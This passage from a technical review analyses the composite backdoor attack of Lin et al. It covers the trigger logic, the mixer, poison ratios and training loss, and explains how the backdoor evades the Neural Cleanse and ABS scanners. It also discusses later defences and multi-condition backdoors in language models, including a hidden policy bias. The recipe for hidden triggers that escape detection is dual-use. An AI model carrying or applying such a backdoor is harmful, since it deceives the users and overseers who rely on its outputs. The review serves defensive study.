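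In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) looked at the models' second and third choices. These were right less often than the first choice but far more often than chance, even though the models had trained with only one label per picture. This is weaker support because some ImageNet classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", look the same, so a correct second choice can be another name for the same object.

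Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) give an example in *CutMix* that is closer to the composite attack. They pasted part of one dog photograph into another and mapped which areas of the combined image a standard network associated with each breed. The maps for "Saint Bernard" and "miniature poodle" highlighted the correct dogs.

### AND or XOR?

This table shows how the two models should answer:

| A in the picture | B in the picture | Clean model | Backdoored model |
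|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Correct label | Correct label |
| Yes | No | A | A |
| No | Yes | B | B |
| Yes | Yes | A or B | C |

The backdoor activates on an AND condition, since the answer changes to C only in the last row, where A and B are both present. Lin and colleagues write that they implant an "XOR-like condition" in the model, but that phrase does not describe when the backdoor activates, because XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of two things is true. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the term "AND logic" for a language-model backdoor that requires both a certain code at the start of the input and a minimum length. Its training set covers the same four cases as the table, and only the case with both conditions has a malicious output.

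XOR does describe when the backdoored model still names one of the two trigger labels. The clean model names A or B in the last three rows of the table, which is OR. The backdoored model names A or B only in the middle two rows, when exactly one of the people is present.

The distinction affects how hard the backdoor seems to learn. No single weighted sum with a cut-off can compute XOR, whereas AND is easy. A classifier picks the highest of several scores, so it can produce the whole table with simple sums. Let a and b measure how strongly A's and B's features appear in a picture, from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present), and suppose the model computes these scores:

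score for A = a

score for B = b

score for C = a + b − 0.5

With A alone, the scores are 1, 0 and 0.5, so the model predicts A. With both people, they are 1, 1 and 1.5, so it predicts C. C's score is higher than A's exactly when b is above 0.5, and higher than B's exactly when a is above 0.5, so the model predicts C only when both people are clearly present. A real network's scores are more complicated, and C's score must also depend on C's own features, but the example shows how a backdoor can combine existing features in a new way.

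The same example helps explain Lin and colleagues' diagram of the attack. Each picture can be drawn as a point on a square, with a increasing to the right and b increasing upwards. Pictures of A are at the bottom right and pictures of B at the top left. The clean model divides them along the diagonal, so it could label a picture of both people, near the top right corner, as either A or B. The backdoored model labels everything in the top right quarter as C. Lin and colleagues describe this as shifting the space between A and B to C. Ordinary test pictures rarely fall in that space, so clean accuracy hardly changes.

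### The mixer

The attacker needs many examples of A and B together to teach the model this rule, but ordinary datasets may not contain them. Lin and colleagues made these examples with a mixer, a procedure that combines two training inputs into one. They designed a different mixer for each kind of input.

For small images, including CIFAR-10 pictures and traffic signs, Lin and colleagues used a half-and-half mixer, which cuts two pictures in half and joins a half of each. The object in a CIFAR-10 picture almost fills the frame, so a mixer has to keep a large part of each picture. The split is random, so any important part of an object, such as an aeroplane's tail, is likely to appear in some of the results.

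The face pictures are larger, at 224 by 224 pixels, and come with a box marking the face. Joining halves would keep too much background, so a crop-and-paste mixer cuts out one face and pastes it beside the other. The attacker can limit how much the faces overlap and let the mixer mirror the pasted face or vary its size and position. One pair of photographs can then produce many different poisoned examples. Li, Zhai and colleagues used random mirroring and shrinking for the same purpose, to make their patch trigger more robust.

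The text mixer splits news items at punctuation marks, so that each piece still makes sense, and replaces the second half of one item with the second half of another. One of Lin and colleagues' examples begins as a report on a lopsided football game and ends as a story about United Nations workers meeting a president. The mixer can also cut both items into as many as four pieces and alternate between them.

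Object detection does not require a mixer, because many photographs already contain several objects and the dataset marks each one with a box. Lin and colleagues could therefore select real photographs of a person under an umbrella. The umbrella's centre had to be above the top of the person's box, and the person's centre had to be between the umbrella's left and right edges. The boxes also had to overlap, and their relative sizes had to suggest that the person and the umbrella were about equally far from the camera. This trigger is more specific than a simple AND, because the two objects must also be arranged in a certain way.

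### Normal, mixed and poisoned examples

The second step is to build the training set. Lin and colleagues write D for the original set and D′ for the attacker's version:

D′ = Dn + Dm + Dp

Dn contains normal examples, unaltered and correctly labeled. Dm contains mixed samples. To make one, the attacker uses the mixer to combine two examples of the same class, K, and gives the result the correct label, K. Dp contains the poisoned examples, each of which combines an example of A with an example of B and has the target label C.

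Lin and colleagues' image experiment used CIFAR-10, with "airplane" and "automobile" as the trigger labels and "bird" as the target:

| Part of the training set | Content | Label | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, Dn | One unaltered picture | Correct label | 25,000 |
| Mixed, Dm | Halves of two pictures from the same class | That class | 25,000 |
| Poisoned, Dp | Half an airplane and half an automobile | Bird | 5,000 |

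Poisoned examples make up about 9% of the 55,000 pictures. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, a 2022 paper on backdoor detection, reuses the same three classes and takes its attack code from Lin and colleagues.

Patch attacks usually stamp the trigger on pictures of many classes. Lin and colleagues used only A and B in their poisoned examples because features from other classes might confuse the model during training. The finished backdoor can also work when a third person is in the picture.

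Cutting and joining pictures is also a common way to improve ordinary classifiers. Yun and colleagues' CutMix pastes part of one training picture into another and divides the label in proportion to area. If 60% of a picture shows a dog and 40% shows a cat, its label is 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat. On ImageNet, CutMix raised a standard network's accuracy from 76.3% to 78.6%. A composite attacker combines pictures in a similar way but labels a picture of an airplane joined to an automobile as 100% bird.

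### Why the attack needs mixed samples

The half-and-half mixer leaves a visible seam where the two pictures meet. Pixel values change abruptly there, and the seam is easier to learn than a combination of an airplane and an automobile. If the training set contains only normal and poisoned examples, the 5,000 pictures with a seam are all labeled "bird". The model can classify every training picture correctly by learning that a seam means "bird".

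Lin and colleagues found that without mixed samples, the backdoor still worked on pictures from the mixer, but often because the model was reacting to the seam. ABS then found a straight line that worked as a trigger. The attacker had accidentally trained an ordinary patch backdoor that a real photograph of an airplane and an automobile might not trigger.

Mixed samples put seams in pictures of every class. If the attacker chooses classes evenly, about 2,500 of the 25,000 mixed samples are labeled "bird". Adding the 5,000 poisoned examples makes about 7,500 "bird" labels among the 30,000 pictures with a seam. That is 25%, compared with 100% without the mixed samples. Pictures with a seam between an airplane and an automobile are still always labeled "bird", so the model has to learn the combination.

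The training set doesn't cover every combination of objects. For example, it has no pictures that join an airplane to a dog, so the model isn't trained to classify them in any particular way. Lin and colleagues propose a defence that tests such pairs.

Attacks on language models use extra examples for a different purpose. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) placed one trigger word in the instruction and another in the text that the model had to process. They expected that the model might learn to react to either word alone, so they added "negative" examples, which contain only some of the trigger words and have the correct output. With n trigger words, each tied to its own part of the prompt, there are 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations. Two words have only two, but Huang and colleagues used seven kinds of negative example for text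 because a user could also put the words in the wrong part of the prompt.

Lin and colleagues didn't need to add examples of this kind because the ordinary data already included correctly labelled pictures of airplanes alone and automobiles alone. If the conditions are not classes in the original task, the attacker has to supply the examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that favours left-leaning policies only if the user both asks about policy and claims to work for the federal government. In the training data for backdoors like this one, 10% of the examples concern the backdoor, and about half of those are near misses with ordinary answers.

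### Why more classes need a smaller share of poison

In Lin and colleagues' face-recognition experiment, only 467 of about 600,000 training pictures were poisoned, or 0.08%. The numbers for their seven tasks were as follows, with averages over several attacks for the three object-detection datasets:

| Task | Classes | Normal | Mixed | Poisoned | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 4 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 9% |
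| Object recognition (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 9% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 17,644 | 17,644 | 820 | 2.3% |
| Face recognition | 1,283 | 299,983 | 299,983 | 467 | 0.08% |
| Object detection (VOC) | 20 | 16,551 | None | 182 | 1.1% |
| Object detection (COCO) | 80 | 115,532 | None | 836 | 0.7% |
| Object detection (ILSVRC) | 200 | 203,080 | None | 503 | 0.2% |

Lin and colleagues set the number of poisoned examples to the size of the original training set divided by the number of classes, which is the average size of a class. This gives 50,000 / 10 = 5,000 for CIFAR-10, 820 for traffic signs and 467 for faces.

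This makes sense because the poisoned examples mainly compete with the correctly labelled pictures of A and B, and pictures of the other 1,280 people have little effect on the backdoor. An average person in the face dataset has about 468 pictures, so 467 poisoned examples roughly match the number of pictures labelled "A". A 9% share here too would mean about 60,000 pictures of A and B labelled "C". A's face would then appear with C's name well over 100 times as often as with A's own, and the model would probably stop recognising A. Lin and colleagues report a milder version of this trade-off, in which a larger share of poisoned examples makes the backdoor more reliable but increases errors on ordinary inputs.

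Topic classification does not follow the rule, which would give 30,000 poisoned examples for four classes and 120,000 texts. Lin and colleagues used 12,000. They explain that a task with so few labels needs a relatively high share of poisoned examples. The share is higher than for face recognition, but the same as for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For object detection, the number depends largely on how many suitable photographs each dataset contains.

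These counts understate the variety of the poisoned examples. For the tasks with a mixer, the program made new mixed and poisoned examples in every round of training, so the model would not just memorise a few combinations. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of airplanes and 5,000 of automobiles, which makes 25 million possible pairs before the mixer varies the split.

### The training loss

The last step is to train the model on D′. Lin and colleagues used a loss with two parts:

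total loss = classification loss + α × similarity loss

The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy and covers all three kinds of examples. The similarity loss covers only examples labeled A, B or C, and α sets its weight. It is computed from embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses internally to represent its inputs. The similarity loss is lower when examples with the same label have embeddings that are close together and examples with different labels have embeddings that are far apart.

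Lin and colleagues used a contrastive loss that Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun proposed in 2006. In its standard form, leaving out a constant factor, the loss for two examples at distance d is:

d², if the labels are the same

(m − d)², if the labels differ and d is less than m

0, if the labels differ and d is at least m

Here m is the distance beyond which the loss stops pushing different classes apart. In the CIFAR-10 attack, an image of an airplane joined to an automobile has the label "bird". The similarity loss therefore moves its embedding towards those of real birds and away from those of airplanes and automobiles. Lin and colleagues added this loss to make training more stable, but they don't report how the attack performs without it.

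They also attacked face verification, where a model decides whether two photographs show the same person by measuring the distance between their embeddings. Training used groups of three pictures, two that should be close together and one that should be far from them. Some groups trained the model to place combined pictures of A and B close to C, and others trained it to place them far from pictures of A or B alone. The finished model also placed A and B much further apart, which may have made room for the combination.

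The attacker can train the whole network from scratch or retrain only some layers of an existing one. For face recognition, Lin and colleagues retrained only the final layers. The attack increased training time by 1.6 hours, to 13.2 hours, for that model and by 11.8 minutes, to 28.2 minutes, for CIFAR-10. Most of the extra time went into making mixed samples.

### What the attacker needs

Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network, has the training data and controls the training, as a dishonest training service or model supplier would. Someone who could only add examples to another company's data could not change the loss or make new mixed samples in every round. The poisoned data would also be easy to spot, since about half of the pictures labelled "bird" in the CIFAR-10 attack show an airplane and an automobile. The attack therefore stays secret only if the customer never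 sees the attacker's training set.

The umbrella attack might need less access, because its poisoned examples are unedited photographs with false annotations and it uses no mixed samples. Lin and colleagues did not test it with a weaker attacker. But Wenger and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot interfere with training, and their backdoors worked with a single everyday object as the trigger.

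Lin and colleagues first hoped to do without the training data. They tried to reconstruct inputs from a trained CIFAR-10 model by searching for pictures that it scored highly for a chosen label. In one version, they made an "airplane" and an "automobile" separately and combined them with the mixer. In another, they searched for a single picture with high scores for both labels. The pictures did not need to look realistic, as long as the model reacted to them as it did to real ones.

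In both versions, the backdoor worked poorly and the model became less accurate on ordinary pictures. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the search, which kept producing the same few combinations of features. The original model had never learned the many ways an airplane and an automobile can appear together, so the search could not recover them. An earlier attack by Yingqi Liu and other researchers had succeeded with reconstructed inputs, but its trigger was a simple patch and the model had much less to learn.

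### Two ways to use the trigger

Lin and colleagues describe two attack modes. In trigger-only mode, the input contains just A and B, and the model labels it "C". A picture of two people is a normal input for a face-recognition model, but this mode would make little sense with a patch, since nobody needs a road-sign classifier to label a yellow square on its own.

In trigger+other mode, the input also contains something from another class. For example, the main subject of a photograph may be person K, with A and B in the background, and the model should still output "C". In a text example, a passage combining war news and football interrupts an article about Microsoft, and the model classifies the whole text as "business".

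This mode is harder for the attacker because K's features compete with the trigger, and success rates were slightly lower. In the simplified scoring example, a clearly visible K has a score of 1. If A and B are small background objects, with a and b both at 0.7, C's score is only 0.9 and the model still outputs "K". Lin and colleagues tested trigger+other mode only on faces and text. The CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign pictures are too small for a third object, and an object detector classifies each object separately, so adding A and B would not change the label for K.

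The attacker needs the mixer only for training. Once the model is in use, two people can produce the combination by standing in front of the camera together, or one person can do so by opening an umbrella. In text, a writer can produce it by changing the subject with a phrase such as "by the way".

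## Lin et al. (2020): what the experiments show and where they stop

Lin and colleagues trained a clean model and a backdoored model for each of seven tasks. The table covers both attack modes, in which the trigger appears either alone or together with something from another class.

| Task | Clean model, ordinary inputs | Backdoored model, ordinary inputs | Attack, trigger only | Attack, trigger + other |
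|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition (CIFAR-10) | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% | – |
| Traffic signs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% | – |
| Face recognition | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| Topic classification | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| Object detection (COCO) | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.721 | – |
| Object detection (VOC) | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.678 | – |
| Object detection (ILSVRC) | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.536 | – |

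The paper's headline figure is an average attack success rate of 76.5%, but this average combines two kinds of measurement. The first four rows give the share of inputs that received the target label, while the last three give mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object detectors.

A detector draws boxes, each with a label and a confidence. In these tests, a box counted as correct if its label was right and the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most of the objects and draws few wrong boxes. The mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes, so a score of 0.721 does not mean that the model detected a false object in 72.1% of the photographs. The four classifiers have an average success rate of 85.5%, and the three detectors have an average score of 0.645.

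Comparing the detectors' attack scores with their scores on real objects makes more sense. On COCO, the backdoored models scored higher on the attacker's false objects (0.721) than on real ones (0.567), but on the other two datasets they scored lower on the false objects. The comparison is rough because the score for real objects covers every class, while the attack score covers only the few target labels.

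The composite trigger is less reliable than a patch, but it looks like an ordinary input. It had a success rate of 85.6% on a collection of traffic signs, while Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, reached 97.4% on the same collection with a white square in the corner.

Lin and colleagues also varied the attack. Requiring four people in the picture instead of two lowered the success rate for faces from 86.3% to 83.6%. Putting three backdoors in one model, each with its own combination and target, lowered it to 84.4%. Neither change lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In topic classification, cutting the news items into up to four alternating pieces restored clean accuracy to 89.7%, matching the clean model, but lowered the success rate from 89.2% to 86.7%.

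Lin and colleagues tried seven combinations for object detection. The most effective was a person holding an umbrella overhead, which the model identified as a traffic light with a score of 0.769. It identified a person walking a dog as a stop sign (0.75) and a cake with a knife as a bowl (0.645). The weakest combination was a keyboard and mouse, identified as a toaster (0.521). That attack used the ILSVRC dataset, and Lin and colleagues attribute the lower scores there to missing and wrong annotations.

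### Tests without a mixer

For the four classifiers, Lin and colleagues measured the success rates in the table on test inputs made with their own mixers. Each classifier had been trained on thousands of inputs from the same mixers, so it could have learned to recognise something about the mixing.

Lin and colleagues therefore made face pictures by hand in Photoshop. The attack worked on eight of nine pictures that showed only the trigger people and on seven of nine that also showed someone else. These results match the larger tests, but with only nine pictures, eight successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to almost 100%. The pictures are also still edited images, and the face-recognition tests include no unedited photograph of the two trigger people together.

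The umbrella attack has better support. COCO already contains photographs of people under umbrellas, so the detection scores come from unedited pictures, 290 for each dataset. Training on real photographs also gave a slightly better backdoor score (0.769) than training with a mixer (0.727). Lin and colleagues then took a few of their own photographs of a person with an umbrella, and these also triggered the backdoor.

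Lin et al. tested the text model with their own sentences. One reports that the Israeli army has sealed off the Gaza Strip, then adds a baseball result after "By the way". The model classified it as "business". For both of these real-world tests, the paper describes only successes and gives no count of attempts, so the tests show that the trigger can occur naturally but not how reliable it is.

Lin and colleagues also tested the attack on face verification. They trained the model on the YouTube faces and tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection they describe as covering different people. The model judged 88.6% of ordinary pairs correctly, and the attack succeeded on 80.1% of the poisoned test data. They take this as evidence that the attack still works on data the model has not seen. However, they give no accuracy for a clean model on the same faces, so the backdoor's effect on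 accuracy is unknown. The training also tied the backdoor to three particular people, so the result is not evidence that any two strangers would activate it.

### How Neural Cleanse looks for a patch

Neural Cleanse is a scanner that uses trigger inversion, searching backwards from a model's outputs for an input pattern that would act as a trigger. It needs the model and a set of correctly labelled pictures. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Getting a model to classify pictures of every other class as "bird" normally takes a large change to the pictures, but adding a small yellow square is enough if the square activates a backdoor.

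The scanner first treats one label as the possible target and looks for the smallest patch that changes nearly all pictures to that label. It describes a patch by a colour pattern and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it completely):

new pixel = (1 − m) × original pixel + m × pattern pixel

It then adjusts the pattern and the mask to minimise

average loss for the chosen label + λ × sum of all mask values

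The first term is low when the patched pictures receive the chosen label, and the second is low when the patch is small. The program adjusts λ as it runs so that more than 99% of the pictures still change label.

The scanner repeats this search for every label and checks whether any label's patch is unusually small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patch sizes for ten labels are 16, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75. The median is 61, and the median distance from it is 5.5. The scanner multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 8.2. The patch of size 16 is 45 below the median, so its anomaly index is 45 / 8.2, or about 5.5. Wang and colleagues treat a label as suspicious if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

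In their own tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and all the clean ones below 2. The search also came close to the real triggers. The attacker's white square on the traffic signs covered 16 pixels, and the scanner found a patch of size 14.7.

On the composite attack, the scanner found nothing. Lin and colleagues ran it ten times on each model, because the search starts from random values, and averaged the results:

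| Task | Anomaly index, clean model | Anomaly index, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition (CIFAR-10) | 1.37 | 1.26 |
| Traffic signs | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Face recognition | Not finished after four days | Not finished after four days |

Both backdoored models score well below 2, and one looks less suspicious than its clean counterpart. To get a picture of a dog classified as "bird" through this backdoor, a patch would have to show recognisable parts of both an airplane and an automobile. Such a patch is large, and painting part of a bird may well take fewer pixels. Lin and colleagues tracked the size of the smallest patch during the search. It dropped quickly in a model with an ordinary patch backdoor. In the composite model, it stayed close to the size in a clean model, and they report the same for ten other models.

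Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) had already shown in *ABS* that Neural Cleanse depends on small triggers. In their tests on CIFAR-10 models, Neural Cleanse found every backdoor whose patch covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those whose patch covered 6%, and none with a larger patch. The half-and-half mixer makes a trigger that fills the whole picture.

### How ABS looks for a neuron

ABS, or Artificial Brain Stimulation, starts by examining neurons inside the network. It is named after a technique in which researchers apply a current to brain cells and observe the effect. Liu, Lee and colleagues observed that training on a fixed trigger tends to produce a neuron that detects the trigger and can by itself push the model towards the target label, whatever else is in the picture.

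The ABS scanner runs the model on an ordinary picture and records how active each neuron is. It then picks one neuron, holds the others in the same layer fixed, and tries different activation values, computing the scores of all labels for each value. A neuron is suspicious if it raises one label's score far above the rest on pictures of every class. By default, ABS keeps the ten most suspicious neurons.

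Some of these neurons are harmless detectors of ordinary features, so ABS tests each suspicious neuron by searching for a patch that strongly activates it while changing the others as little as possible. It stamps the patch on more pictures and measures the share that change to the target label. The model's score is the largest share found for any neuron. A second search does the same with image filters, which change the colours of the whole picture.

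In tests on 177 backdoored models, most ABS scores were 0.9 or higher. Clean models usually scored lower, although two types of network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 0.8. In those cases, ABS had found a patch resembling antlers, which made the model answer "deer".

The best patch that ABS could build changed the classification of 22% of the pictures for the composite CIFAR-10 model and 24% for the clean one. Both models scored 0 in the search for filters.

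The scoring example from the previous section shows why stimulating one neuron does not reveal a combination. The score for A was a, the score for B was b, and the score for C was a + b − 0.5. If ABS raises the neuron that measures a, the scores for A and C rise by the same amount. ABS ranks a neuron by how much more it raises its best label than its second-best, and here that difference is zero. On a picture of a dog, where b is 0, C stays half a point behind A however active the neuron becomes. ABS would have to raise both neurons together to expose C.

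Liu, Lee and colleagues had already stated this limit. They assumed that each target label has one trigger and that a single neuron is enough to reveal it, and they wrote that attacks using combinations of triggers were beyond the scope of ABS. Stimulating groups of neurons would be possible, but the number of groups is very large. Yingqi Liu and Xiangyu Zhang, who helped develop ABS, also co-wrote the composite attack paper. The test therefore confirmed a weakness they knew about, and it provides less evidence about how ABS handles attacks within its stated scope.

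### What each part of the training set contributes

Lin and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models without parts of the recipe, and retrained only some layers of a finished clean model. All the backdoored models in this table had 5,000 poisoned examples.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | ABS score, patch | ABS score, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 82.7% | – | 0.24 | 0 |
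| Full recipe | 82.4% | 80.8% | 0.22 | 0 |
| No mixed samples | 81.2% | 98.4% | 1.0 | 0 |
| No normal examples | 78.7% | 79.9% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Full recipe, last layer retrained | 80.9% | 22.5% | 0.36 | 0 |
| Full recipe, last 3 layers retrained | 82.7% | 62.8% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Full recipe, last 5 layers retrained | 82.3% | 77.0% | 0.28 | 0 |

Without mixed samples, the success rate rose to 98.4%, but largely because the model reacted to the seam, which appeared in every test picture with the trigger. The ABS scanner found a line-shaped patch that changed the model's output for every picture, giving a score of 1.0. Adding mixed samples lowered the measured success rate by about 18 percentage points and kept ABS from detecting the backdoor.

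Leaving out the normal examples exposed the backdoor in a different way. ABS now found a filter that worked on every picture, rather than a patch, probably because it picked up the seams as a general change in the image. Clean accuracy also fell by four points. Lin and colleagues found that the mixed examples were more alike than the normal ones and had none of their outliers, so a model trained only on mixed examples learns less about what real pictures look like.

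The number of layers an attacker needs to retrain depends on the model. In the scoring example, the last layer could produce the backdoor by itself by adding up existing signals. In the real network, retraining only the last layer gave a success rate of 22.5%, apparently because the earlier layers do not supply clean enough signals for "airplane" and "automobile" when each object is cut in half. Retraining five of the seven trainable layers raised the rate to 77.0%, close to the result of training from scratch. In the face-recognition attack, Lin and colleagues retrained only the last three layers and reached 86.3%.

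### How much the scanner tests cover

According to the abstract, "none of the injected backdoors can be detected by either scanner", but the tests cover less than this suggests. Neural Cleanse finished on two of the seven tasks, and Lin and colleagues ran ABS on one, because the published program worked only with CIFAR-10. Neither scanner produced a result for faces, news topics or any of the object detectors. Neural Cleanse is designed for image classifiers, so it did not apply to news topics or object detection. ABS also detected two of the backdoored models in the table above, so the claim holds only for models trained with the full recipe.

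The missing result for faces is the most unfortunate, since face recognition is the paper's main example. The scan ran out of time, so it doesn't show whether Neural Cleanse can detect the backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches one label at a time, and the face model has 1,283. Wang and colleagues had scanned a model with the same number of labels in 5.2 hours, but their network was smaller and its images had about a twentieth as many pixels. They give a scan time of up to 17 days for a network with the same design as Lin and colleagues' and 2,622 labels. At that speed, 1,283 labels would take about eight days.

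Wang and colleagues had also proposed a faster version for this situation. It stops each search early, keeps the 100 labels with the smallest patches, and runs the full search only on those and another 100 chosen at random. On their face model, this cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the infected label, along with nine false alarms. The same saving would reduce eight days to about two, less than the four days Lin and colleagues allowed. The faster version would probably have missed the composite backdoor too, since it also looks for small patches, but Lin and colleagues don't report trying it.

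The results of the tests that finished fit the explanation well. Both scanners look for a compact feature that controls the output, and the full recipe does not create one. When the incomplete recipes created one by accident, ABS found it immediately. The other backdoors would therefore probably have escaped detection too, but this is an inference from a few small image classifiers.

### Pictures without a right answer

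A backdoor makes a model give a wrong answer where a right one exists. But a classifier that can output only one name has no fully right answer for a picture of both A and B, since "A" and "B" are each half right. The backdoor's answer, "C", is clearly wrong, so it does cause an error, but a clean model's answer would not be much use either.

The harm the trigger-only attack could do depends on how a system feeds images to the model. The attack needs a system that passes the whole scene to a classifier and acts on the single name it returns. Many designs for a door camera would locate each face and pass it to the model separately, so the model would never see A and B in one input and the combination could not activate the backdoor. Software written for one face at a time might also reject a picture that shows two.

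The right answer is clearer for inputs in trigger+other mode, where the model should name the main subject and ignore the trigger. The success rates of 81.7% and 84.1% in this mode are therefore better evidence of harm, although they cover only two tasks. There is no ambiguity for an object detector, because it can label the person and the umbrella separately and the image contains no traffic light.

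Lin and colleagues say that clean models very rarely give the target label for inputs with the trigger, but they don't report the rate. Their claim is plausible for faces, since a clean model is unlikely to pick one particular unrelated person out of 1,283. The figure would have been useful for the tasks with four news topics or with small pictures, where half an airplane may resemble a bird.

### Backdoors that go off by accident

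The objects that form a trigger, such as a person and an umbrella, can appear together without an attacker arranging it. The object-detection datasets suggest how often this happens, because the poisoned examples were natural photographs that met the attacker's rule. They made up roughly one in 140 training photographs in COCO, one in 90 in VOC and one in 400 in ILSVRC. If a camera took pictures like those in COCO, the trigger would appear in about 70 of every 10,000, and a user might soon notice the backdoored detector reporting traffic lights where there are only umbrellas.

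The detectors' mAP on ordinary photographs barely fell, but it would barely fall even if false traffic lights were common, because mAP is an average over COCO's 80 classes. If the score for traffic lights alone dropped by 0.08, mAP would drop by 0.001, the difference between the clean and backdoored models in the table. Lin and colleagues do not give separate scores for the target labels, where the damage would appear.

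Lin et al. report that the face and news triggers do not occur naturally in the test sets, so clean accuracy on those sets does not measure how often the backdoors would activate by accident. Two chosen people may rarely appear together on camera, which makes the face trigger fairly safe for the attacker. But ordinary news can combine world affairs and sport, as in a story about an Olympic boycott, and could activate the news trigger by accident.

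The paper also does not report how often partial triggers activate the backdoor by mistake. A picture that combines A with some other person should not produce "C", and neither should one that combines an airplane with a truck. The model correctly handles one near miss in the paper, a photograph with people and an umbrella that nobody is holding overhead.

### Counting the predictions for mixed pairs

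Lin and colleagues proposed a defence that looks for combinations directly. The defender takes two random pictures, joins them with a mixer, and records the model's prediction. After many repetitions, the defender can list, for each class, how often mixed pictures made with a picture from that class received each label.

An idealised example shows how a defender can detect the backdoor. Suppose that a clean CIFAR-10 model, given an image made from halves of two classes, outputs each class half the time. Of 100 images that join an airplane to a random picture from any of the ten classes, it labels about 55 "airplane" and 5 with each of the other nine labels. A backdoored model outputs "bird" for the 10 images that contain an automobile and for 5 of the 10 that contain a bird, so "bird" appears 15 times instead of 5. Repeating the test with automobiles in place of airplanes gives the same excess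 of "bird" labels, but repeating it with dogs does not. The defender can conclude that airplanes and automobiles together produce "bird".

The defence converts such differences into one number for the whole model, called the rule intensity. A single threshold separated four clean CIFAR-10 models from six backdoored ones. The defence also detected all six backdoored models in the table of training variants, including the one whose attack worked only 22.5% of the time. This is a good result against an attack that had evaded both scanners, but four clean models are too few to estimate how often the method raises false alarms.

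Lin and colleagues call the method preliminary. They describe it as slow, and they could not run it on the face model, where it would have taken more than 11 hours. Random sampling would also need many pictures before any one pair of people appeared often enough to matter, because 1,283 people form 822,403 possible pairs.

The defender also has to know how the attacker's mixer works, at least for small or complicated pictures. The backdoored models had high rule intensities when the defender's mixer cut the pictures the same way as the attacker's, but when it cut them diagonally, the values were low and the defence failed. An attacker has no reason to reveal the mixer. The diagonal result also raises a doubt about the attack itself. If the CIFAR-10 backdoor reacts much less to an airplane and an automobile joined along a diagonal, what the model learned may still depend partly on how the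 halves fit together.

The method examines only pairs, but in the face-recognition experiments, combinations of three and four people worked almost as well as combinations of two. A group of 1,283 people can form about 351 million different trios.

### Later tests and extensions

Yingqi Liu and Xiangyu Zhang returned to the problem a year later in *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which tested what would happen if ABS searched for larger patches. The team used the published attack code to train five composite models on CIFAR-10, added 20 clean ones, and let ABS build patches covering up to 600 of the 1,024 pixels in a picture.

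ABS now flagged all five backdoored models, but also all 20 clean ones. A large enough patch can change the label in any model, because it can cover most of a dog with something that looks like a bird. Liu, Shen and colleagues call such patches natural triggers. A useful scanner has to distinguish them from triggers an attacker planted.

EX-RAY does this by comparing features inside the network. It first finds the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes two classes, say dogs and birds. Swapping just these features between a picture of a dog and one of a bird also swaps the model's answers. EX-RAY then finds the features that distinguish a picture of a dog from the same picture with the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch works by adding ordinary features of a bird, and EX-RAY does not report a backdoor. In one composite model, the patch that produced "bird" contained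 car wheels and had little in common with real birds, so EX-RAY reported a backdoor.

| Method | Backdoored models flagged, of 5 | Clean models flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| ABS with large patches | 5 | 20 |
| ABS with large patches and EX-RAY | 5 | 4 |

This shows that trigger inversion can find composite backdoors if the scanner allows large patches and then filters the results. So a trigger made of existing features is not completely hidden, because wheels are still the wrong features for a bird. But the method wrongly flags one clean model in five, which is a lot if backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, the method would flag those 10 and about 198 clean ones, so fewer than 5% of its warnings would be correct.

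An attacker who knows about EX-RAY can also train against it. Liu, Shen and colleagues tested this using an ordinary patch as the trigger. During training, they penalised the model whenever its internal activations for triggered pictures differed from those for real pictures of the target class. With a strong penalty, EX-RAY still caught the backdoored model but also flagged 65% of clean ones. The penalty also lowered the backdoored model's accuracy on clean pictures from 89% to 82%. They did not test this attack with a composite trigger.

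*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* describes a different test on the same CIFAR-10 attack. The method uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of internal features are active together. This suits a trigger that combines two familiar things in an unfamiliar way. Of the ten labels, only "bird" scored above the method's threshold. The analysis compared ordinary pictures with pictures containing the trigger. Someone who has just downloaded a model usually has no triggered pictures, so the result applies more to a system already in use, where such pictures may appear among the inputs.

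Both of these later tests reused the airplane, automobile and bird example, in which a mixer joins two tiny pictures, so they don't show whether a scanner could find the same kind of backdoor in a model with 1,283 faces or in an object detector. The 2025 search for wearable triggers in face recognition included combinations of objects.

Language-model researchers have mainly adopted the idea of a trigger with several conditions, as in the attacks of Huang and colleagues and *MetaBackdoor*. Such triggers are harder to activate by accident than a single word, and a defender who tries one word at a time would not find them. However, the attacker still has to insert a word or code, much like a patch. The news classifier of Lin and colleagues reacts to a change of subject without any fixed word. It is closer to their original idea, because a defender would have to search through meanings instead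 of words.

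## Poisoned training data in language models: the 250-document experiment

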